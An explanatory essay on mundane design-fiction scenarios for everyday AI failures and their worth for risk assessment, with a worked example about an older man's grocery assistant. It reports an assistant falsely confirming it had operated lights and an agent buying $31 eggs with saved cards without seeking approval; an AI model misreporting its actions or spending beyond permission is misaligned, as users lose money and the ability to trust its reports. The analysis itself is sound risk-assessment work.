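# Mundane near-future scenarios for everyday AI failures in homes, clinics and welfare offices, and their value for risk assessment

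## What mundane scenarios are and what they are meant to improve

A mundane scenario is a short account of ordinary people using a near-future product that works only partly, in surroundings much like today's. The form comes from design fiction, in which designers make objects or stories from an imagined future so that people can discuss what living with a technology would be like. Mundane scenarios about artificial intelligence describe small failures, such as a speaker that plays the wrong song, clinic software that files a note under the wrong patient, or a benefits letter that nobody at the office can explain. Designers adopted the form to improve conversations and products. Its inventors did not set out to answer whether it also improves risk assessment, which involves identifying possible harms, judging how likely and how severe they are, and deciding what to do about them.

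### One false alarm, told three ways

Home cameras used to send alerts such as "motion detected" and leave the owner to work out what had moved. Google's *Gemini for Home*, which announces an AI assistant for household devices, describes more helpful alerts that say what is happening, for instance that a delivery driver is putting a package on the porch and walking away. Suppose such a camera tells its owner, who is at work, that there is a person in her family room, but the house is empty.

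In a utopian version of the story, the software corrects its mistake in about a second. It compares the shape with the family's coats, withdraws the message before she has read it, and never makes that error again. Burglary has almost disappeared from her town.

In a dystopian version of the story, the police get the message at the same time as she does. Officers break down the door, and the camera company hands over two years of footage from inside the house. Her insurer cancels the policy because the address now has an incident on file, and she can't find anyone to appeal to.

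In the mundane version, she walks out of a meeting, opens the app and sees an empty room. The "person" was probably the dressing gown on the door. The same thing happened last Tuesday. She marks the description as wrong, unsure whether that does anything, then mutes the indoor alerts until the weekend, and by then she has forgotten that they are off.

The last version stays close to what users of the real product describe. The Ars Technica review *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room* describes such an alert, which reported a person in the family room when nothing was visible on the camera feed. The software also mistook dogs for deer, and correcting it made the mistake less frequent but did not eliminate it. Users quoted by Android Authority, a technology site, were divided. One was told that a Tesla had come to the house when the car was a Toyota Corolla, another found the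 identification of car models "spot on", and a third thought the summaries were mostly accurate but switched off the indoor cameras after the first day.

Utopian and dystopian framings present a future as already judged, either wholly good or wholly bad. A mundane scenario instead leaves a designer with questions to settle, such as how an alert should read when the software is unsure, whether a muted camera should remind its owner that it is muted, and how many false alarms a household will tolerate before it mutes everything.

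### Design fiction and the diegetic prototype

The term "design fiction" is older than the practice designers now know by that name. In his 2005 book *Shaping Things*, the novelist Bruce Sterling said he had been writing design fiction for years and that a normal reader would never think to separate it from science fiction. He thought design fiction made more sense on the page because its writers give up some of the miraculous to stay practical, whereas science fiction writers borrow the grandeur of science for effects they need not explain.

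Julian Bleecker, of the design studio Near Future Laboratory, extended this practice from Sterling's prose to objects. The studio's *Design Fiction* (2009), his introduction to an essay of the same title, defines the practice as "making things that tell stories". The essay began as a reply to the researchers Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who had argued that science fiction helps to shape the technologies engineers build. Bleecker criticized the futures imagined by economists, accountants and engineers, in which everything is always faster, smaller and cheaper and has more features.

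The objects used to tell these stories are called diegetic prototypes, a term Bleecker credits to David Kirby, a scholar of science in film. Film scholars call the world inside a film its diegesis. A diegetic prototype exists only in that world, but it works there, and the characters treat it as an everyday object. *The Future Is Now* (Kirby, 2010) opens with *Threshold*, a 1981 film about the first permanent artificial heart. Eleven doctors advised the film-makers, and one of them, Robert Jarvik, based the on-screen heart on his own device. The film addresses public doubts about artificial hearts. A donated heart fails, which shows why an artificial one is needed, and the doctors assure the patient that she will be the same person afterwards. When the surgeon switches the device on, the audience hears a faint whirr and sees blood flowing through it in close-up. In December 1982, a patient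 in Utah received Jarvik's real artificial heart.

The people behind the prototypes in Kirby's cases wanted the technology to exist, and they avoided scenes that would have made it look risky. Kirby calls the results "pre-product placements". A mundane scenario uses the same technique to show a technology with everyday faults, like those of a home printer. The technique is just as persuasive when used this way, so a well-made prop can make a fault look as certain as *Threshold* made a cure look, whatever the real odds.

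Sterling later built what became the standard definition of design fiction around Kirby's term. He told Slate (2012) that it is "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". He wanted people to concentrate on possible objects and services rather than whole worlds and geopolitical strategies. He also objected to hoaxes, saying that a designer who tries to convince people that an invented thing exists is committing fraud. The distinction between fiction and hoax matters more when a scenario is used in a risk assessment, because a reader could mistake an invented incident for a reported one.

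*Our Approach of Design Fiction* (2015), by the studio Near Future Laboratory, lists everyday items such as product catalogues, user reviews, unboxing videos and medical prescriptions among the studio's prototypes. For one project, about 15 designers wrote the quick-start guide to a self-driving car, which forced them to work out what an owner does in automatic mode and what might go wrong. The studio treated the guide as a means of prompting discussion, which it counted as the project's outcome.

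The same document contains the best-known statement against the two extremes, which is that design fiction lets people talk about futures that escape the usual "bifurcation into utopian and dystopian". The statement is usually attributed to Fabien Girardin, a co-founder of the studio, though the studio signed the answers only with its initials. The studio avoids the extremes because it wants to start conversations, check whether a client's vision is sane and uncover perspectives that the client has missed. It describes itself as neither exuberant about new technology nor convinced that algorithms will end in ruin. It looks three to five years ahead, while older scenario planners looked as far as thirty.

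The studio also makes "implications without making predictions", and it keeps ideas even when the technology is impossible or too expensive today. Both choices are sensible in a workshop, but they are a drawback in risk assessment, because an assessor has to know which of the imagined faults the product is likely to have.

### Foster's Future Mundane

The British designer Nick Foster named the ordinary strand of design fiction and set out its rules. According to Dezeen's *Nick Foster*, he has worked with Apple, Nokia, Sony and Dyson and led design at Google's research lab, Google X. In his 2013 essay, Core77's *The Future Mundane*, he argues that industrial designers copy the look of science-fiction films, which comes from the films' need for a plot with heroes and extraordinary events. A design vision needs only a story, meaning a sequence of things that happen, and giving it the look of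 a film makes it twee and idealised. Foster based his alternative on the "mundane science fiction" that the novelist Geoff Ryman proposed in 2002, which is set on or near Earth and uses believable technology.

The people in Foster's futures are what the film industry calls background talent, or extras, such as the man at the bus stop or the taxi driver. Designers usually design for a hero, an aspirational super-user whom most customers will never resemble. In a welfare office, the extras are people like the claimant (a person who applies for or receives a benefit) who fills in the form on a borrowed phone, or the clerk who has four minutes for the case.

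Foster's second element is what he calls an accretive space, where new things pile up beside old ones. A new screwdriver goes into a toolbox of inherited tools, and most homes have a drawer full of cables. Imagining a product in such a space helps find faults, because it can work perfectly in the laboratory and fail when used alongside something older. An AI note-taker in a clinic has to work with a records system from another decade and a doctor who still writes on paper.

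Foster's last point is that the future world will be partly broken. His example from the cinema is the cereal box in *Minority Report*, whose singing cartoon will not stop until the hero throws the box across the room. He writes that for nearly everyone, failure will mean a Skype call without sound rather than a rocket about to hit the planet. He quotes the science-fiction author Frederik Pohl, who was paraphrasing Isaac Asimov, as saying that a good story should predict the traffic jam as well as the automobile. Pohl's point extends beyond Foster's use of it, because every car in a traffic jam may be working. A writer who looks only for malfunctions will miss harms that come from many people using a working product at once.

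Foster answered the charge that this approach ignores wars and famines by saying that there will still be breakfast. He has kept to the idea since. In the conference talk *The Future Mundane*, Foster (2015) allowed for spacecraft and artificial skin in the future but insisted that it would also contain garbage, staplers and milk. Propela's *Nick Foster in The New York Times* summarises an article in which he objected to both bombastic corporate forecasts and dystopian streaming series.

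Foster's former collaborators have since shifted the emphasis from breakage to invisibility. Near Future Laboratory's *What Is The Future Mundane* still mentions dings, patches and workarounds, but its definition is about technologies that blend into daily life until they are almost invisible. He made a similar point in 2013, when he wrote that an innovation soon stops amazing anyone. The change in emphasis shifts the harms a scenario reveals from malfunctions to what people have stopped noticing or doing for themselves.

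### Risk assessment and the Collingridge dilemma

A mundane scenario can help an assessor identify a hazard and see why its severity varies so much, but the error rate has to be measured. Suppose, with invented figures, that a home camera records 50 clips a day and its software detects a person in an empty room once in 1,000 clips. The household then gets a false alarm about every 20 days, and a million such households get 50,000 a day in total. A false alarm is a nuisance for an owner in a meeting but much worse for someone hiding from a violent former partner.

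*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, describes approaches to anticipating technology that range from probability-based risk reduction to imaginative and participatory exploration of possible futures. Mundane scenarios belong at the imaginative end. Imagination Lancaster's *Future Mundane on Film* (2024) describes an attempt to bring them nearer to practical use. Researchers set up a living room in a caravan with connected and AI devices from a near future. To find obstacles to acceptance early in the design process, they combined design fiction with sociological breaching experiments, which disturb an everyday expectation so that people notice it.

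The case for working early rests on an argument that David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, made in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. However, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

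Technologies become harder to change over time for more than one reason. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points to the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) adds that users grow accustomed to a product and build social practices around it. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) suggest that if behavioural scientists had simulated social media before its designs were settled, they might have noticed people comparing themselves with those better off or dwelling on moral outrage.

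Rahwan and his co-authors think the problem could be addressed either by keeping regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence or by predicting the effects sooner. They doubt that stories alone are enough for prediction. Futures researchers have mostly relied on expert intuition and qualitative scenarios, which don't measure behaviour, so the three propose putting present-day participants in controlled simulations of a future technology and recording what they do. They concede that such an experiment cannot be valid in the ordinary sense, since the world it is about does not exist yet and may never do so.

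Collingridge put less faith in foresight than many who cite him. Genus and Stirling show that he wanted technologies to remain corrigible, meaning open to correction after the fact, and that he recommended keeping several options available, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing how entrenched it becomes. On his view, a scenario is worth having even if it is wrong about the future, as long as it helps a design team identify which features people would find hard to give up, while there is still time to build in an alternative.

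### Three kinds of everyday harm

A casual failure is a small, everyday malfunction or misunderstanding that the user may not report. *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, September 2026) describes one in Google's smartwatch software. Users asked Gemini, Google's assistant, to operate lights or air conditioning, and it confirmed that it had done so when nothing had happened.

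Habit change is a lasting change in what people do, check or remember because a product does it for them. For example, a man who used to walk round the house at night to check that the heaters were off now asks his smart speaker and goes to bed. Nothing has malfunctioned, and he may well be better off. But if the speaker wrongly confirms that the heaters are off, one now stays on until morning, whereas before he would have noticed and made a second trip downstairs to turn it off.

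A person is dependent on a product when losing it, or using it less, causes them distress or leaves them unable to manage. The man's mother, who lives alone, has controlled her heating by voice for three winters and no longer knows how to work the panel on the wall. When the maker withdraws the service in January, she sits in the cold until someone visits.

Some of these kinds are easier to detect than others. A casual failure may appear in a device's logs, or on a user forum if someone posts about it. Habit change produces no event to log, and dependence can stay hidden until the product is gone. A company that judges risk by counting complaints will therefore see only some of the casual failures and few of the other problems.

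The Collingridge dilemma also applies more strongly to some of these harms than to others. A company can correct a casual failure by software update long after release, and Google said that it had fixed the smartwatch fault. Updates do not always solve the problem. Google intended an August 2026 update to improve the assistant's recognition of songs and artists, but *Gemini for Home is botching simple Spotify requests* (Steele, 2026) reports that in November a user who asked for the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" got an album called "Live in the Yellow Submarine". Even so, another update is easy to release. The man's lost evening round and his mother's inability to use the wall panel cannot be fixed that way, so the argument for imagining harms before release is stronger for habit change and dependence than for glitches, which are the easiest to write stories about.

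### Four criteria for a better-informed assessment

There are several standards for judging whether a scenario better informs risk assessment, and a scenario may meet some but not others. The easiest to state is coverage, which is the share of the harms a product went on to cause that the scenarios had named beforehand. If a product caused ten known harms and a team foresaw six of them, coverage is 60 per cent. A team could raise its coverage by listing every conceivable mishap, so the measure should be paired with a count of the imagined harms that never occurred. Coverage also leaves out any harms that nobody reported.

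Whether mundane scenarios make probability judgements more accurate is a separate question. If assessors give each of 100 possible faults a 10 per cent chance of occurring, about ten should occur if their judgements are accurate. A common score for a single forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a fault a 10 per cent chance scores 0.81 if it occurs and 0.01 if it does not. Mundane scenarios improve accuracy if people who have read them score lower, on average, than people who have not.

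Mundane scenarios are also meant to inform design and release decisions. An assessor may know that false alarms will happen, and even how often, without knowing what to change. A useful scenario points to something that a team can alter, measure or refuse to ship, such as the wording of an uncertain alert, a manual control that stays in place, or a number of false alarms per month above which the team delays release. A scenario that only makes readers uneasy doesn't help with these decisions, even if it is accurate.

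The remaining criterion is whether the scenario influences the people who make the decisions. The manager who sets the release date, the hospital that buys the software and the minister who signs the contract may never see the workshop where designers discussed the scenario. Influence shows in what they do afterwards, such as a delay, a changed requirement or a cancelled purchase. It is weak evidence of influence if participants say they found the exercise thought-provoking. This criterion is also the easiest to meet for bad reasons. Jarvik and his fellow consultants tried to win over the public with a film in which the artificial heart caused no complications, and viewers had no way to judge from the film how often a real one would.

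## Writing a scenario in which an AI product partly fails

People without design training can write a mundane scenario. *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) asked lay writers for about 300 words of fiction, with a setting, characters who want something, and a plot that leads to an effect on users or society. The writers set their stories five years ahead in their own society. According to *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), the aim of such stories is to be plausible.

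The same length and distance suit a story about Derek, a widower of 78, whose household assistant reorders his groceries and medicines.

### The steps in order

A scenario writer should record what the product can do before inventing any events. The maker's description is a good start but not enough. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, which presented an early AI agent for using websites on a person's behalf, suggested saved prompts for restocking groceries and said the agent would ask the user to take over for payment details. In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and it bought a dozen for $31. According to his account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, the agent could do this because he had given it his logins for grocery services, which also gave it access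 to the credit cards he had saved there. OpenAI admitted, in a reply that the NZ Herald printed, that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, OpenAI's later agent mode asks permission before a purchase. A writer therefore needs two lists, one of what the maker promises and one of what similar products have done.

Derek's assistant keeps a list of what he buys and reorders things when they should be running out. It sends his repeat prescriptions to the supermarket's pharmacy, so everything comes in one delivery. The software takes an item off the list if he returns it, but it can't detect whether he has swallowed a tablet.

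Next, the writer chooses a user and someone else whom the product affects. Here the second person is Derek's daughter Karen, who lives two hours away. She set up the assistant and gets a weekly summary on her phone, so she can misread the situation in a way that he can't. Writers who keep choosing people like themselves can use a rule from one exercise in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026), where teams had to pick one person they could easily relate to and one they could not.

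The next step is to describe the routine before the product arrives, so that a reader can see what the product has changed. *Of Pill Boxes and Piano Benches* (Palen and Ballegaard, 2006) examines the home-made methods older people use to organise their medicines and remember to take them. Researchers who interviewed 22 older adults reported in *Generations* that some described their medicines by appearance, and that a changed dose or a switch to a generic name might confuse people. Derek keeps his blood-pressure tablets by the kettle and knows them by their blue box. He used to walk to the chemist every fourth Thursday, and the woman at the counter would tell him if the packet had changed. Her remark was an unplanned safety check, and it was lost without anyone deciding to remove it.

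The next step is to add one small problem and its cause. The blue-box tablets are out of stock, so the pharmacy switches Derek's prescription to the same drug in a white box. The assistant handles the change with rules that make sense for groceries. It announces "item substituted", as it would for biscuits, and Derek returns the white box because he always returns substitutes he doesn't recognise. The software then takes the white box off his list, and since the blue one is no longer on his prescription, no tablets are on order.

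"Medication errors" would describe this fault too vaguely. Govers and colleagues similarly advised their teams that, for a chatbot companion, "mental health" is too broad for a developer to act on, while "sycophantic relationships with the companion" is specific enough to suggest a remedy.

A scenario should follow its characters through the next day, month and year, because different harms appear at different times. The next day, Derek still has tablets left and notices nothing. A month later, he has taken none for about three weeks. After a year, the mistake is long over, but he has stopped going to the chemist and Karen has a new weekly chore.

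Finally, the scenario should end before anyone draws a lesson. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) generated stories about AI in the news with prompts that ruled out solutions, closing analysis and characters who reflect on the implications. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) kept nearly the same rules. The reason given in the 2024 prompt is that readers should do the interpreting. A moral is also a problem in risk assessment because it usually favours one remedy before the team has considered any others.

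### A weak draft and a better one

A weak draft of Derek's story might read as follows.

> In 2031 Derek, 78, depends on an AI assistant to run his entire life. One morning it stops ordering his tablets. He has nobody to call, and the company does not care. Days later he collapses on the kitchen floor, beside a fridge full of yoghurt. As the ambulance drives away, Karen realises that we have all put too much trust in machines.

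A better draft uses the same man and the same missing tablets.

> The delivery came on Thursday at ten past four, and Derek checked the bags against the list on the kitchen screen. The list ended with *2 items substituted*. One was the biscuits, rich tea for digestives, and he handed them back to the driver, who was used to it. The other was a white box with a long name on the label. His tablets came in a blue box, so he handed that back too. There were six of the old ones left by the kettle. He took one every morning until Wednesday and supposed that the rest were on their way. When he used to walk down to the chemist, the woman there would tell him if they had changed the packet, but he hadn't been down since the clocks went back. Karen read the summary on the train: *2 substitutions, 2 returns. Nothing else to do.* She had worried that he would just keep whatever turned up, so she sent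 him a thumbs up. In March the nurse took his blood pressure twice and asked if he was taking his tablets. He said he took what they sent him, and she asked him to bring the boxes in next time. By the following winter he still got rich tea about one week in three, and Karen was ringing every Thursday at half past four so that he could read her the names off the labels.

A team could work on this version the same afternoon. Its members could debate whether to use the word "substituted" for both a medicine and a biscuit, whether returning a medicine should cancel the order, and who should hear about it. They might also ask why Karen's summary indicated that there was nothing else to do.

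### The Futures Wheel

A story follows one path, so a writer needs a way to see the others. One way is the Futures Wheel, which Jerome Glenn invented in 1971 as a graduate student in education. It needs only paper and a pen. *The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021) describes how a group writes a change in the middle of the page and draws a spoke to each direct, or first-order, consequence. The leader then tells the group to forget the middle and asks what each first-order consequence would lead to. The answers form a second ring, and the group adds a third the same way.

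Bengston (2015), in an article also called *The Futures Wheel*, suggests asking at every stage, "If this occurs, then what might happen next?" He advises groups of four to six people to finish each ring before starting another, because following a single chain outwards encourages linear thinking. He usually stops at third-order consequences because the links beyond them become too tenuous.

The middle of Derek's wheel says "The assistant orders his tablets with his groceries". The table shows part of what surrounds it.

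| First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|
| Derek stops walking to the chemist | Nobody tells him when a packet changes | He returns tablets that he needs |
| Derek stops walking to the chemist | The chemist loses other regulars like him | It cuts its opening hours |
| Tablets follow the rules for groceries | A returned box cancels the order | A nurse considers a stronger dose for a man who is taking none |
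| Karen sees every order on her phone | She notices when he buys less food | She visits before he becomes ill |
| Karen sees every order on her phone | Derek dislikes her knowing | He buys his whisky elsewhere, in cash |

KnowledgeWorks' *Futures Wheel* advises writing consequences as news headlines, which keeps them specific, and not expecting a cohesive story from the whole wheel. Derek's story uses only some of the wheel's entries. The chemist's shorter hours would never come up in it, because Derek no longer goes there, but they matter to a neighbour who has no assistant. The wheel is therefore useful for finding systemic risk, meaning harm that spreads beyond single users, which a story about one household can easily miss.

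Wheels grow quickly. If every entry leads to five more, three rings hold 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 consequences. A wheel about ageing forests that Bengston describes came close, with 5, 26 and 122. Probability falls with each ring. If each consequence has an even chance of following from the one before, a third-order consequence has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, yet on paper it looks as likely as the others. Glenn acknowledges that the wheel can blur probability and timing, and that a group may mistake a correlation for a cause. Some versions add a round in which participants score each consequence for likelihood and desirability.

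Users of the method disagree about which entries to allow on the wheel. Under the "rule of unanimity", which Glenn credits to Peter Wagschal and which Govers and colleagues adopted, an entry goes on only if everyone finds it plausible. Bengston accepts even remote possibilities. Unanimity keeps out wild speculation, but it also lets five people who have never managed an elderly parent's prescriptions overrule the one who has. For risk assessment, it is safer to write down every suggestion and score them afterwards.

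Groups also tend to stay within their own field. Glenn noticed that economists listed mostly economic effects, so he made a second version that requires entries under set headings. The European Commission's *Futures Wheel* worksheet uses social, technological, economic, environmental and political headings. Each round allows 5 to 10 minutes for ideas and 20 for sorting them, and the worksheet has an optional last step for identifying risks. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) tries the wheel on a chatbot companion, with language models supplying some of the starting risks.

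### Choosing a form

Once the events are clear, the writer can present them in several ways. The costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Form | Cost | What it reveals | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of about 300 words | A few hours for one writer | The order of events and what each person believed | What the screen looked like |
| Comic or picture with a short story | Several days, fewer with an image generator | Layout, wording and who else is in the room | Slow changes over months |
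| Fictional manual or letter | A day or two, with help from someone who knows the real document | Who is responsible and what the user must do | Whether anyone reads it |
| Staged room | Months of work by a team, plus equipment | Reactions that people would not have thought to mention | What happens after they go home |

Pictures make a writer settle details that prose can leave vague. *Generative AI and News Consumption* (Kiskola, Rydenfelt and colleagues, 2025) pairs images of imagined news services with very short stories. In one, a smart television detects a second person coming home, blends the couple's news preferences, and uses an artificial presenter whose looks and voice please them both. The team held two two-hour workshops, and one researcher then spent a week adding ideas. The team drafted 12 fictions and cut them to six, which they showed to experts to draw out concerns.

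Documents are better at exposing gaps in responsibility. After workshops with older people, Imagination Lancaster produced documents for an invented profession, the smart object therapist, including a job application and an intervention report with a prescription. In Derek's case, the document might be a letter from the pharmacy saying that he has declined his medicine. Whoever drafts it must decide whether to give a phone number for the pharmacy, the supermarket or the assistant's maker, and may find that none of them has agreed to take the calls.

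A project can use more than one form. *The Cost of Being Connected*, a thesis on smart homes, began with a booklet of news articles from the future, which gave non-experts a broad view of the findings. It then narrowed its focus to one question, using a film to explore what might happen if smart devices developed dementia as their hardware and software aged.

### The living room in a caravan

The staged room is the most expensive form. *Experiencing the Future Mundane* (Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues, 2024) reports a public test of one, the caravan living room, to find out whether people would accept television programmes that an AI system adapts as they watch, using their personal data. Asking them directly has limited value, because people seldom put into words what they expect of something as ordinary as watching television.

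The team therefore turned to the breaching experiment, which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel described in 1967. In his first example, 23 students asked acquaintances to clarify remarks that were already clear. One woman mentioned having a flat tyre, and the student asked what she meant. She replied with hostility that a flat tyre is a flat tyre. Her irritation exposed a rule she had probably never stated, that listeners should fill in the obvious for themselves. Crabtree and his co-authors argue that a breach only has to make a familiar scene strange enough for people to start talking about it, and that it can do this without upsetting anyone.

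Their scene was an evening in front of the television, and it built on an earlier installation, the Living Room of the Future, which *Making a Room for the IoT* describes. An early paper on the caravan, *Experiencing mundane AI futures* (Pilling, Coulton and colleagues, 2022), set out the broader aim of learning how well people can understand and manage smart products.

The team fitted a small caravan with a sofa for three, a bookshelf, a potted plant and a large screen. A voice like that of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, greeted visitors and explained what data it was collecting. A robotic arm emerged from a cupboard and pointed a camera at their faces. In the paper's sample session, the voice told the audience that a face profile showed a medium to high risk of heart disease within ten years, and a printer produced a receipt for them to sign. Then a short drama began.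 The lights changed colour with each scene, and a fan blew on the audience when wind blew the heroine's hair. Afterwards the printer listed the data that had supposedly shaped the programme.

Researchers outside the caravan watched and listened, then triggered the effects by hand. The caravan used no AI, facial recognition or profiling.

In May and June 2023 the team parked near cafés at Media City in Salford, a centre of television production, and at the Bath Digital Festival. They interviewed 30 people in Salford and 20 in Bath, for about 15 minutes at a time.

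The vast majority of these visitors did not want the system in their own homes. They took it for granted that companies collect their data, and one idea raised was that this is now part of a "covenant" with society, but they objected to a machine using the data to decide what they watched. Many disliked the thought of AI studying their faces at home and distrusted whoever might buy the results. Some feared for their free will. One wanted to discuss a programme with friends who had seen the same version, and another worried about the expense if new equipment broke down.

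They also described what might change their minds. The AI would have to assist them but leave the choices to them. Every data source would stay off until they switched it on, and they would be able to see what the system was collecting and why it had made a decision. They also wanted a kill switch, a way to have the service delete their data, and some human oversight.

The study shows that a staged room can draw detailed objections from passers-by, but it is weaker evidence of how common those objections are. The team approached people at two venues connected with media and technology, and chose not to classify them by age, background or familiarity with AI. The staging may also have suggested some of the answers, since someone who has just faced a robotic camera is likely to mention surveillance. The researchers deliberately made the hidden technology more noticeable, arguing that there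 would otherwise have been little to discuss. They consider their findings richer than those of a BBC study that used workshops with 150 people, but that study had a broader scope and nobody tested the two methods side by side.

One short visit also could not show habit change or dependence, which take months to develop. The imaginary television did roughly what its makers intended, so the interviews provide more evidence about products that work but are unwelcome than about products that partly fail. The researchers expect different results in places where people watch television differently, such as rural India.

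The method also raises an ethical problem, because the team never told participants that people were operating the system. Some visitors suspected it, but others may have gone home believing a machine had assessed their hearts. Sterling's objection to design fictions that pass as real applies here, and a company copying the method should tell visitors, before they leave, that people operated the system.

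### Common faults

In a hidden advertisement, the failure exists to show off the product. Derek's assistant might spot the missing tablets within an hour, apologise and offer him a premium plan with a pharmacist on call. A scenario is this kind of advertisement if another feature from the same maker solves the problem and nobody loses any time or money.

A scenario with everyday details such as a kettle and biscuits is still a dystopia if everything breaks at once and everyone behaves badly. In the weak draft, the software stops, the company doesn't care and the man collapses, all within a few lines. It helps to list what still works. In the better draft, the food arrives, the driver is patient and the nurse notices that something is wrong, which is closer to Foster's idea of a world that is only partly broken.

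Writers often use words such as "malfunctions" and "glitches" when they haven't given a failure a cause. An engineer should be able to recreate the situation from the story. Fowler's account of the eggs has enough detail for this: his request, the saved cards, the first shop's $20 minimum order and the agent's switch to a second shop. A writer needs to describe such circumstances but need not identify the defect in the code, since OpenAI itself was still investigating why its agent sometimes failed to ask for confirmation.

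The remaining fault is giving the user no alternatives. Superflux's short film *Uninvited Guests* (2015) avoids it. Thomas, a 70-year-old widower, lives alone with smart devices that his children have sent him. Vice's *Uninvited Guests from Superflux on Vimeo* lists among them a fork that counts calories and a bed that monitors his sleep. Thomas dislikes taking orders from the devices and rebels. A writer can check a draft by listing what else the character could do. Derek could ring the chemist or ask Karen, so the story has to explain that he does neither because nothing seems wrong to him. Some people do have nowhere else to turn, such as a claimant whose welfare office accepts only online forms. The scenario should then say who closed the counter and when, because somebody made that decision and could reverse it.

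## Choosing who imagines the failures

Derek's story depends on the fact that some people recognise their tablets by the colour of the box. A software developer might never learn this, but a pharmacist would know it, and a daughter like Karen might too. The choice of authors limits which failures a set of scenarios can contain, because even a careful method will not produce one that none of them was in a position to think of.

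In 2020, many machine-learning researchers had to imagine harms because NeurIPS, one of their main conferences, asked for a statement with each paper on possible misuse and "the consequences of failure". Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read 35 of these papers for *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*. They suspected that researchers often overlook harms because of what the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called a failure of imagination, meaning that their picture of the future is too limited to match what happens. Clarke also warned of failures of nerve, which stop people from imagining new inventions at all, but AI researchers in 2020 had little trouble imagining inventions.

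In the statements, authors repeatedly took "benefits" to mean benefits to companies and governments, treated harm as an obstacle to deploying the technology or as something that happens in wars and mass disasters, and expected bad intentions from users but not from developers. These ideas of harm leave out everyday problems such as a returned box of tablets. Other statements were better, and one pointed out that a method might put crowd workers who label data out of work. Boyarskaya and colleagues don't report how often each theme appeared, and they studied researchers, who may differ from product teams.

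Even an engineer who foresees a harm may have reason to leave it out of a document that her employer will read. Some of the NeurIPS authors used the impact statement as a sales pitch. European law leaves much of the assessment of "reasonably foreseeable risks" to the companies that provide the technology, and Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, repeat a warning that such companies may concentrate on the risks that disrupt their business least. Better prompts might help developers imagine more harms, but they would not change developers' incentives. To address those, a team needs authors who have no stake in the release.

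### Dystopias that some people already live in

Designers can also make the opposite mistake of presenting something ordinary elsewhere as a future horror. Michael Burton and Michiko Nitta's project *Republic of Salivation* depicts a future in which the government feeds citizens rationed meals. In *Futuristic Gizmos, Conservative Ideals*, published by Modes of Criticism, Prado de O. Martins and Vieira de Oliveira object that this is already the reality in many developing countries. They think the project is typical of speculative design, the wider practice of designing for imagined futures, where dystopias tend to express a fear of losing first-world privileges.

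A critic quoted on MoMA's *Republic of Salivation* page extends the objection to wealthy countries, where prices, food stamps and income management (rules on how claimants may spend their benefits) already shape what people eat. *Cheat Sheet for a Non- (or Less-) Colonialist Speculative Design*, an earlier piece that the essay's two writers signed A Parede, acknowledges that some of their colleagues in design found such complaints greatly exaggerated.

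Mundane scenarios are open to the same criticism as Burton and Nitta's project, though the project is far more dramatic. Foster's example of an everyday failure, a Skype call without sound, is familiar to people with a laptop and someone to call, but for a welfare claimant an ordinary failure may be a payment that doesn't arrive.

The objection also matters in practice, because a writer who labels a harm speculative when it has already happened to somebody ignores the evidence it left. A team can interview the people concerned, look for records and perhaps count cases, instead of guessing how the harm unfolds.

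### What ordinary users write

*My Future with My Chatbot*, the study that supplied the format for Derek's story, collected stories from ordinary users. Researchers recruited 135 people in the United States through Prolific, an online panel, and asked them to write about how personal chatbots might affect users or society. The stories had to be creative but plausible, and based on the writer's own experience. Participants first read about what chatbots can do and about four limitations: accuracy, privacy and security, bias, and a poor grasp of context. After writing, they explained in at least 50 words why the impacts in their story mattered to them. The task took about 45 minutes on average and paid $9.75, with a $2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories.

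Fifteen people wrote about something other than the effects of chatbots. Fourteen more withdrew when the researchers told them that a detector had flagged their stories as probably machine-written, so it seems that about one recruit in ten had used a chatbot to write their story. That left 106 stories.

The researchers marked passages that described an impact, compared them and grouped them into themes, without using a fixed list of impacts. They then recorded which themes appeared in each story. The table gives the totals, and a story could count in more than one cell.

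| | For individuals | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 47 stories (44.3%) | 5 stories (4.7%) |
| Harms | 40 stories (37.7%) | 26 stories (24.5%) |

The ordinary users who wrote scenarios often expected chatbots to benefit the person using them, but hardly ever expected them to benefit society. Some of the imagined harms came from malfunctions, such as a useless customer-service bot, but more came from relying on a chatbot that worked. Characters lost skills, saw less of other people or felt they were no longer in control. Asking ordinary users to write scenarios is therefore most useful for identifying habit change and dependence, because a company's own data is least helpful there.

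No coded category covers catastrophes such as mass deaths or AI systems escaping human control. The harms to society come under the economy, social cohesion, ethical use, religion and what it means to be human. The closest to a disaster are mass unemployment, the concentration of power in a few technology companies and, in one story, a falling birth rate. The researchers had asked for plausible stories about personal chatbots only five years away, and had just shown the writers a list of everyday limitations, so the absence of catastrophes is not evidence that the writers thought them unlikely. Kieslich and colleagues themselves warn that the information participants receive can bias the impacts they write about.

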